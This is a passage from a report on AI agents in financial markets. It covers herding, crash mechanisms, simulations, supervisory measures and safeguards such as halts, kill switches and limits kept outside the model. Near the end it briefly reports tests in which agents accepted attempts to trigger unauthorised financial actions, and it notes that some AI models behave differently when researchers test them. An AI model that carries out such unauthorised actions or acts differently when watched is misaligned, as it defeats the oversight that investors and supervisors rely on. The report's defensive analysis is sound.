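The official report blames a large automated order in a market already under stress. Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, was more cautious in the statement *Crash Cart* (2010), saying there was no single culprit.

The size of the order alone cannot explain the crash. Within the previous year, the same company had run a selling program at least as large. That time it combined manual trading with algorithms that accounted for price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it completed the whole program in about 20 minutes.

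The timing of the sales also suggests that the supply of buyers mattered at least as much as the amount of selling. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts when the price reached its low. It sold the other 40,000 or so in the next six minutes, while the price was rising rapidly.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, credits its five-second pause with giving buyers time to return. The recovery began almost immediately afterwards, which is consistent with that explanation, but one episode can't show what would have happened without the pause. CME Group also argued in a letter to the SEC that its markets had functioned properly that day, a conclusion it had an obvious interest in reaching.

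The data company Nanex disputed that the program had sold aggressively, saying it never placed orders that would execute immediately. Kirilenko and colleagues cite later work by Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which do execute immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen also suggested that the usual arbitrage between the E-mini and the main S&P 500 fund had broken down, which would have kept buyers away.

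In 2015, five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing, or placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. They said his program had put pressure on the E-mini for more than two hours before the steepest fall. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, but his plea does not establish how much his orders contributed to the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues could not have detected cancelled orders because their data contain only completed trades.

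None of these accounts depends on machine learning. The selling program followed a fixed rule that a person had chosen. The crash is good evidence that simple programs can interact badly in a thin market, but it doesn't show whether programs that learn or read would do better or worse.

### False news as a test

False news is a cleaner test of how markets react because it doesn't change what companies are worth, so any lasting price move is a mistake. In April 2013, a false Associated Press tweet about explosions at the White House lowered the Dow by about 145 points, or about 1%, not the 1.45% that Dugast and Foucault give.

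On 22 May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on Twitter. The S&P 500 fell about 0.3%. Local officials said there had been no explosion, and the index recovered within minutes.

In February 2024, the ride-hailing firm Lyft published a profit-margin forecast with an extra zero, and its shares rose 67% in after-hours trading. They lost much of the gain after Lyft corrected the figure. Meng and Chen cite the case as an example of correlated algorithms.

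The size of the reaction seems to depend on how credible the source was and how thin the market was. The smallest move followed a picture from unreliable accounts during normal trading hours, and the largest followed an official company statement in the evening, when few people trade. The first two cases therefore don't show that programs had become harder to fool by 2023.

In all three cases, prices moved back once someone corrected the facts, so the first trades did not set off a lasting spiral. But the corrections came quickly, and a false story that lasted all day would give lenders time to demand repayment and loss limits time to take effect. These episodes also can't establish that programs are more likely than people to trade on false news, because public price data don't show which orders came from programs, and a person who sees an Associated Press report of a bombing may sell too.

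### Currency programs that traded alike

Similar trades do not always make prices less stable. Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2014) provide the best counterexample in *Rise of the Machines*, a study of three major currency pairs from 2003 to 2007. The trading platform marked which orders came from computers, so they did not have to infer algorithmic trading from order patterns.

To find out whether the programs traded alike, Chaboud and colleagues counted how often two computers traded with each other. If computers placed half of the orders and traders met at random, a quarter of all trades would be between two computers. If the programs all wanted to buy at the same time, they would need people to sell to them, and fewer trades would be between two computers. The researchers found fewer of these trades than random matching would predict, which suggests that the programs' strategies were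 highly correlated.

They nevertheless found no evidence that algorithmic trading raised volatility. It made prices more efficient, partly because programs quickly removed inconsistencies between the three exchange rates. When programs buy the same underpriced currency, their trades are correlated, but those trades correct the price. Meng and Chen cite this study to support their theory of AI-driven crashes. It supports their premise that algorithms trade alike, but it counts against their inference that similar trades lead to instability.

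The result may not apply to shares in a crisis, because major currencies are among the most liquid assets in the world and the data end before the worst of the 2008 financial crisis. The study shows that correlated trades can be harmless when r is low, but it provides little evidence about what happens when r is high.

### AI agents for household portfolios

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulates a market in which AI agents manage money for many households. Each agent forms a view of 20 large US companies, adjusts its client's portfolio and checks the risk every day. The agents follow mathematical rules and are not real LLMs, but Kohli bases several of the rules on data:

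- The share returns come from 8,312 trading days between 1990 and 2022.
- One provider supplies the AI model for 80.5% of clients, which was the leading chatbot's share of usage in September 2026.
- The correlation between different providers' views is 0.48, from the experiments by Ross and colleagues.
- The agents manage 5% of the market in the main version and between 1% and 15% in others.

Half of the agents reduce their holdings when volatility rises. Some 30% halve them when a client has lost more than 15%.

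With these numbers, the agents' views are equivalent to only about two independent opinions, however many clients they serve. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) derives a similar limit on how much diversification can reduce expected losses on the worst days.

Kohli's simulation separates losses in single shares from losses in the whole market. An agent that favours one share usually sells another to buy it. If most agents agree, they crowd into some shares and out of others but sell little of the market overall. Concentrating clients on fewer AI models therefore did not increase market-wide selling. Among agents with strong views, the worst falls were larger when every agent had an independent view (2.05%) than when all used one provider (1.44%).

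Market-wide selling came mainly from the automatic risk rules, which made many agents sell at once. Kohli measures the effect by how far the agents' own trades pushed prices down over five days, using the fall that was exceeded only 1% of the time. This fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. It was about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with automated advisers that had the same views but reviewed each client only monthly, because the agents checked daily and traded immediately. Ordinary volatility barely changed, rising from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market.

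The feedback between sales appears to have been weak. Even in a version designed to strengthen it, with price impact proportional to order size and risk rules for every agent, Kohli estimates an r of only 0.06. That gives a multiplier of 1.06, so most of the damage came from agents selling at the same time for the same reason rather than from sales triggering more sales. But the estimate uses only the agents' response to the previous day's return, so it could miss selling that builds up over several weeks.

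Kohli also replayed past market falls with agents managing 10% of the market:

| Episode | Largest fall without agents | Change with agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1998, Long-Term Capital Management | 25.3% | 2.5 points deeper |
| 2000–01, dot-com crash | 26.3% | 1.1 points deeper |
| 2008, financial crisis | 67.8% | 1.5 points shallower |
| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | 1.8 points deeper |
| 2018, volatility shocks | 23.2% | 0.9 points deeper (could be chance) |
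| 2020, Covid crash | 39.7% | 8.6 points deeper |
| 2022, bear market | 17.8% | 0.2 points shallower (could be chance) |

The agents did the most harm in the fast crash of 2020. In the long decline of 2008, they sold early and began to buy back before the lowest point, so the final fall was slightly smaller.

These figures are not estimates of what would have happened, because the replay adds the agents' sales to the actual prices of 2020 as if those prices contained no forced selling. Real funds with volatility targets and loss limits also sold that March, and some of their clients might have used AI agents instead. The simulation also leaves out investors who would have bought when prices fell further.

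The finding about concentration depends on what the agents disagree about. In the main simulation, they mostly disagree about which shares to prefer. When Kohli gave the agents five days of falsely pessimistic views, concentration mattered a great deal. An error at a provider with 80% of clients lowered the market by 1.05% at its worst, compared with 0.19% for a provider with 10%. When every provider made the same error, the market fell by about the same amount however clients were divided. An LLM that wrongly tells its users to sell all their shares would resemble this test more than the main simulation.

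The evidence that concentration causes crowding in individual shares is also weaker than Kohli's conclusion suggests. Stronger views clearly increased crowding, but spreading clients equally over ten providers reduced it by only 1% to 5%. One likely reason is that different providers' models already produce very similar results.

The risk rules matter in the simulation partly because it assumes that so many agents use them. Kohli takes the types of rule from existing funds, but has no data on how many AI advisers use them. The simulation is therefore most useful as a warning to look for shared risk rules, because advisers with different AI models can still sell together if they use the same rule, and this may not show up in ordinary volatility.

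### Calm markets with larger crashes

Two other studies also suggest that AI could make markets calmer on most days but worse in a crisis. Meng and Chen use the same multiplier, 1/(1 − r), but with a different kind of feedback:

r = φρβ / λ′

As in Meng and Chen's work on signal half-lives, φ is the share of institutions that use AI and ρ is the correlation between their signals. The new term, β, measures how strongly a wrong price changes the company's real value in the next period, for example because a low share price makes borrowing more expensive. λ′ is price impact, adjusted for this feedback. With φ = 0.70, ρ = 0.60 and β = 0.28, Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35. The multiplier is then between 1.18 and 1.54, which would make losses in a crash 18% to 54% larger.

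The estimate has a basic problem in how it treats market depth. In Meng and Chen's model, price impact falls as more investors use AI, because dealers can partly predict their correlated orders. They describe this as a loss of market depth, but lower price impact means a deeper market, in which each sale moves the price less. Because their formula divides by price impact, a deeper market produces a larger r, whereas in the example at the start of this section it produces a smaller one. Their claim that r grows faster and faster as adoption rises depends on dividing by a falling price impact. If λ′ were constant, r would rise in proportion to adoption.

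The inputs are uncertain too. Meng and Chen infer β from how slowly gaps between prices and estimated values close, and acknowledge that investors who learn gradually would produce the same pattern. They had no data on individual orders, so the paper's intraday crash figures come from the model, including an 8.5% fall in 15 minutes during the Japanese market's plunge of August 2024. The market did fall 12.4% in one day, but Meng and Chen have no trading records that link the fall to AI.

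They also report that institutional portfolios were about a third more similar in the second and third quarters of 2020 than in normal times, and call this direct evidence of herding in a crisis. But US share prices had reached their low in March, so the increase came during the recovery, when rising prices for large technology stocks could again have produced it without any herding.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Herding and Systemic Fragility in Financial Markets*, Sabkha and Jbir use real daily returns on the shares of major US financial firms from 2010 to 2025. They estimate AI adoption from the text of the firms' annual reports, and measure herding by how widely the returns are spread each day. When the market moves sharply, returns normally spread out because some shares react more than others. If the returns bunch together, investors may be buying or selling the shares without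 distinguishing between them.

One study found that AI adoption did not increase herding on average, and that higher adoption went with less financial stress in normal times. When the market was falling, however, returns bunched together more if AI adoption across the sector was high, especially after 2017.

One would expect this pattern if AI made markets calmer but more fragile, and it comes from real prices rather than simulations. But it doesn't show that AI trading caused the bunching. The annual reports describe AI use by the banks and other firms whose shares are in the study, while the herding measure depends on the investors who trade those shares. A bank that uses AI to detect fraud counts as an adopter even if nobody uses AI to trade its stock. AI adoption also rose during a period that included the Covid crash and the US bank failures of 2023, which gave investors good reason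 to sell financial shares at the same time.

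## What supervisors can observe and which safeguards might work

If AI makes markets calmer on most days but worse in a crisis, supervisors will not see the danger by watching day-to-day volatility. They would have to find out which investors trade alike, and why, and have safeguards in place before a sell-off starts.

### Official assessments since 2025

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) treated AI in financial markets as one of four areas of concern, alongside AI in banks' and insurers' core decisions, reliance on AI providers, and cyberattacks. That October, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank currently saw no systemic risk from the use of AI in markets. Hall named herding as a potential risk, according to journalist Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI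 Risk*.

The Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this in a letter that lawmakers published in April 2026. *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the Bank was running scenario analyses and simulations, including tests for herding. In her 30 June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents could amplify volatility in a stressed market if they respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers. She added that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

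By November 2026, Hall also sounded more worried, saying that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Two weeks later, the Bank of England wrote in its Financial Stability Report that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. According to Business Quarter, the committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. Its warnings are therefore mainly about what could happen if firms give agents more authority.

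In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, began consulting on 12 sound practices for AI adoption, covering matters such as management oversight, testing and incident management. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued new guidance on model risk in April 2026. Ren and colleagues note that this guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly.

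Rules for individual firms can prevent many mistakes, but ten funds could each follow all 12 practices and still sell the same shares on the same morning. Breeden and the Financial Policy Committee both make this point. The committee notes that agents could cause market-wide problems even when each one works as intended.

### What a supervisor would have to know

To find out whether AI-assisted signals make investors trade alike, a supervisor would need to link each trade to an account and each account to the model behind its decisions, then compare positions across firms.

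Linking trades to accounts is the easiest part. Brokers' records and order audit trails already let US supervisors reconstruct who ordered what and when.

Those records do not show which model produced a signal. Brokers could label accounts that AI agents control. Robinhood, at least, seems able to count them, since it reported more than 150,000 by September 2026 (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*). But a label on automated orders would miss a fund manager who asks an LLM about a company and then places the order by hand, and most current use is of that kind. Even a correct label can go out of date when the vendor updates the model.

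Ren and colleagues list five things a reviewer needs in order to reconstruct an agent's decision: the timestamped inputs, the stated reasoning, the link between the order and its purpose, the model version, and any human intervention. The most complete of the studies they reviewed recorded three of the five.

With such records, a supervisor could test for herding directly by rerunning an agent's decision without the information about other traders' orders. If the agent makes the same trade, it was probably not following the market. The supervisor would need more than one rerun, because a changed decision could be due to chance. In tests that Ren and colleagues describe, frontier models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time.

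### Measuring herding in trade data

The standard measure of whether a group of investors trades in the same direction comes from the economists Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who used it in 1992 to study pension funds. For one share in one period, it is

H = |b − p| − average |b − p| expected by chance

Here b is the fraction of buyers among the funds that traded the share, and p is the average of b over all shares. Subtracting p allows for periods when the funds have new money to invest and buy more of everything. The last term is needed because even funds that decide independently will rarely split exactly in line with p.

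Suppose ten funds trade the $100 share and eight of them buy, while across all shares half of the funds' trades are purchases. The gap is 80% minus 50%, or 30 percentage points. If each of the ten funds tossed a coin to decide whether to buy or sell, the gap would still average about 12 points. Subtracting this gives an H of about 18 points. If 80 out of 100 funds bought, chance would explain only about 4 points and H would be about 26. Researchers average H over many shares and periods because a high value for one share means little.

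Despite its name, the measure also picks up spurious herding, so eight funds that all read the same news would produce the same 18 points as eight funds that copied each other. It also ignores the size of trades. Every purchase is somebody else's sale, so the measure works only for a chosen group of investors. A supervisor who wants to study the users of one LLM must therefore identify them first, and could then compare them with similar funds trading the same shares in the same weeks without the LLM. No study that Ren and colleagues reviewed had applied the measure to AI agents in live markets.

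Kohli proposes a measure that a supervisor could calculate without seeing anyone's individual trades. Each investment platform scales its clients' daily net trades so that each client's have an average of zero and a variance of one. The platforms then add them all up. If N is the number of clients and S is the day's total,

effective number of independent clients = N² / average of S²

If 1,000 clients trade independently, S² averages 1,000 and the effective number is 1,000. If they all always make the same trade, S² is 1,000,000 and the effective number is 1. If S² averages 500,000, the 1,000 clients trade like two independent clients.

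The platforms could use encryption to combine their totals so that the supervisor sees only the overall sum, with random noise added to protect clients' privacy. In Kohli's simulation with 100,000 clients, the noise changed the estimate by only about 0.2%. But with this measure, too, a shared response to genuine news appears as a loss of independence.

Kohli also tested which measures supervisors could use to anticipate market-wide selling. In 240 simulated markets, an index combining the variability of the agents' total trading, market volatility and price impact explained 56% of the variation in later tail losses. The agents' share of the market explained 23%, and the concentration of AI providers explained none. The index has an advantage in this test because Kohli derived its formula from the same model that generated the markets. The result is still a reason not to use the number of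 AI providers as a measure of crash risk.

### Project Logos

Central banks are also building their own simulations. Project Logos is a collaboration between the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and two centres of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), LLM agents act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, and researchers compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to know how the agents interpret information, allocate capital and respond to constraints, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike.

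If both kinds of manager sell together after a price fall, the cause may be a shared risk limit rather than the language model. According to BIS's poster *Project Logos*, the researchers also plan to test ways of changing the agents' behaviour. Breeden suggests, as one possibility, writing public policy objectives into agents' goals.

The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and had reported no results. Because the agents manage portfolios, the findings may be of little use for understanding high-frequency trading or the supply of quotes within a day.

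### Matching safeguards to mechanisms

Each safeguard addresses a different mechanism:

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trading halt | A selling spiral that has already started | Delays price discovery, and traders may rush to sell before it |
| Order or position limit | A single program that trades too much | Also blocks large trades that are justified, and many small orders can still add up |
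| Kill switch | A faulty or compromised agent | May remove a buyer or dealer when the market most needs one |
| Model diversity | An error or attack that affects one model | Does not help when different models make the same mistake |
| Staggered execution | Many agents trading at the same moment | Prices adjust more slowly, and others can trade ahead |
| Stress test | A common reaction that nobody has noticed | Agents may behave differently in a real crisis |

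### Trading halts

A halt gives buyers time to return, which lowers the price impact of each sale, although investors still have to sell the same number of shares. In the previous section's example of a spiral, reducing price impact from 4 cents to 2.5 cents cut the fall from $40 to $10, so a halt that brings buyers back early enough could prevent most of the fall.

A halt also stops justified price moves. If good news makes the $100 share worth $110 and trading stops at $105, the price stays wrong until trading resumes, and shareholders who need cash have to wait to sell.

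A halt can also cause the fall it is meant to stop, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose the price is $94 and trading will close for the day if it falls to $93. A fund that needs cash by evening will sell immediately, even if it would otherwise have waited for a better price. If enough funds do the same, the price reaches $93 because of the rule.

China's experience in January 2016 is consistent with this. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes when the main index moved 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The market hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it closed within minutes of reopening from the pause. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. Chinese shares were also under pressure for other reasons, so the episode cannot show how much of the selling the rule caused.

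Halts may also be too slow for AI agents. Wang and Saxena simulated a market in which hundreds of LLM-based agents reacted to a false headline. The pause that US exchanges apply to large individual stocks never started in 300 runs, though prices crashed in many of them. The real rule starts a pause only if the price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds, so it can miss a shorter fall.

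### Limits and kill switches outside the model

Two other safeguards did work in the same simulation. One automatically froze an agent's orders without waiting for the LLM to respond, and the other enforced hard loss limits outside the model. Each prevented the crash and also stopped agents that sell into a falling market from deepening a crash that had begun for other reasons.

Instructions in an agent's prompt are a weaker safeguard than separate software that checks its actions. Ren and colleagues describe a test with 36 attempts to make an agent carry out unauthorised financial actions. An agent without special protection accepted all 36, and one with the rules in its prompt accepted 20. When separate software checked each action against the agent's mandate, it blocked all 36 and allowed all eight legitimate actions. The test was small, but it supports putting limits where the model cannot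 override them.

Many firms may not have such controls. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches or failure-reporting procedures for AI models. None of the seven published trading-agent programs they examined enforced a loss or position limit outside the LLM, although these are academic designs, not the systems large funds use.

Both safeguards can do harm if many firms apply them at once. Loss limits that force funds to sell help cause selling spirals. A limit that only blocks new risk is safer for the market, though it may leave the fund with larger losses. Switching off a faulty seller reduces the pressure on prices, but switching off a dealer removes standing offers to buy, as automatic pauses did in the Flash Crash. Breeden raises the possibility of market-wide kill switches for faulty AI models, which would need to avoid this problem.

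### Slower and less uniform selling

Kohli used the October 2026 simulation of AI agents managing household portfolios to compare safeguards. The table shows how each one changed the agents' contribution to the worst five-day market falls when they managed 5% of the market:

| Safeguard | Change in tail loss | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI providers instead of one dominant one | No change | ±5 points |
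| Much more personalised views for each client | +6% | ±3 points |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% | ±6 points |
| Giving agents different risk rules | −52% | ±6 points |
| Capping the agents' total trading at 10% of daily volume once it passes 20% | −35% | ±4 points |
| The last three together | −63% | ±4 points |

Limits on automation worked, but diversifying the models' views did not. Adding random noise to each agent's views made matters worse, because the agents traded up to 11 times as much.

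The best safeguard depended on the agents' risk rule. When every agent reduced its holdings as volatility rose, giving them different thresholds cut tail losses by 65%, compared with 19% for slower trading, which still left all the agents seeing the same rise in volatility. When every agent instead sold after its client had lost a set amount, slower trading cut tail losses by 34%, while varying the thresholds had no clear effect, since clients with different portfolios already reached their loss limits at different times.

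The combined limits reduced tail losses by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions. They had no measurable cost to clients, but the estimates were imprecise, ranging from a loss of about 1% a year to a gain of almost 3%.

Kohli's simulation leaves out the harm that slowing trades can do to price discovery. Its agents' trades never bring new information into prices, so they can only push prices away from value, and slowing them can only help. Real AI-assisted signals sometimes contain information. If funds had to spread their purchases over five days after the contract news, the $100 share might take most of a week to reach $110, which would bring back the drift that machine reading is supposed to remove. A rule that slows only automatic sales triggered by losses or volatility would avoid much of this harm, since those sales reflect little information about a company's value.

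Slower selling also gives other traders time to notice it and sell first. The high-frequency firms that van Kervel and Menkveld studied began to follow large institutional orders after about seven hours, and a five-day sale would give them far longer. Kohli acknowledges that such traders could dampen the sell-off or trade ahead of it, but the simulation does not include them.

Another weakness of the cap on trading volume is that, if it were based on current volume, it would loosen whenever traders passed the same shares back and forth, as they did with futures contracts in the Flash Crash. Basing it on an average from earlier days would be safer. Kohli's simulation avoids the problem by holding normal volume constant.

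### Where model diversity helps

Model diversity still helps when a single AI provider makes an error. In Kohli's simulation, such an error did less damage when the provider had fewer clients. Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion about attacks. If many trading agents share a model, adding more agents does not spread the risk, because one manipulated input can affect them all. Using different models, or separating the systems they run on, can contain the attack.

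Using diverse models offers little protection against mistakes that most of them share, so Ross and colleagues argue that diversity cannot remove the risk by itself. Limits on automation worked better against such mistakes in Kohli's simulation. When every provider gave falsely pessimistic advice for five days, the combined limits reduced the market's fall from 1.22% to 0.64%.

### Stress tests for agents

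A stress test could reveal shared mistakes and risk rules before they cause losses. The Bank of England already runs exercises in which financial firms respond to a crisis over several rounds, learning after each round what the others did. Supervisors could give the same scenario to the AI agents that funds use and add up their orders to see how much they would try to sell in total. Repeating the exercise with a lower price would show how much more selling the first round would cause.

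Such a test disrupts trading less than a permanent limit would, because it does not delay real orders. But its results may not hold in a real crisis. Goldstein argues that a trading algorithm cannot detect whether it is in a laboratory. That argument applies to simple learning programs, but Breeden cites evidence that some newer AI models behave differently when researchers test them. Firms would also have to repeat the test whenever a vendor updated the model.
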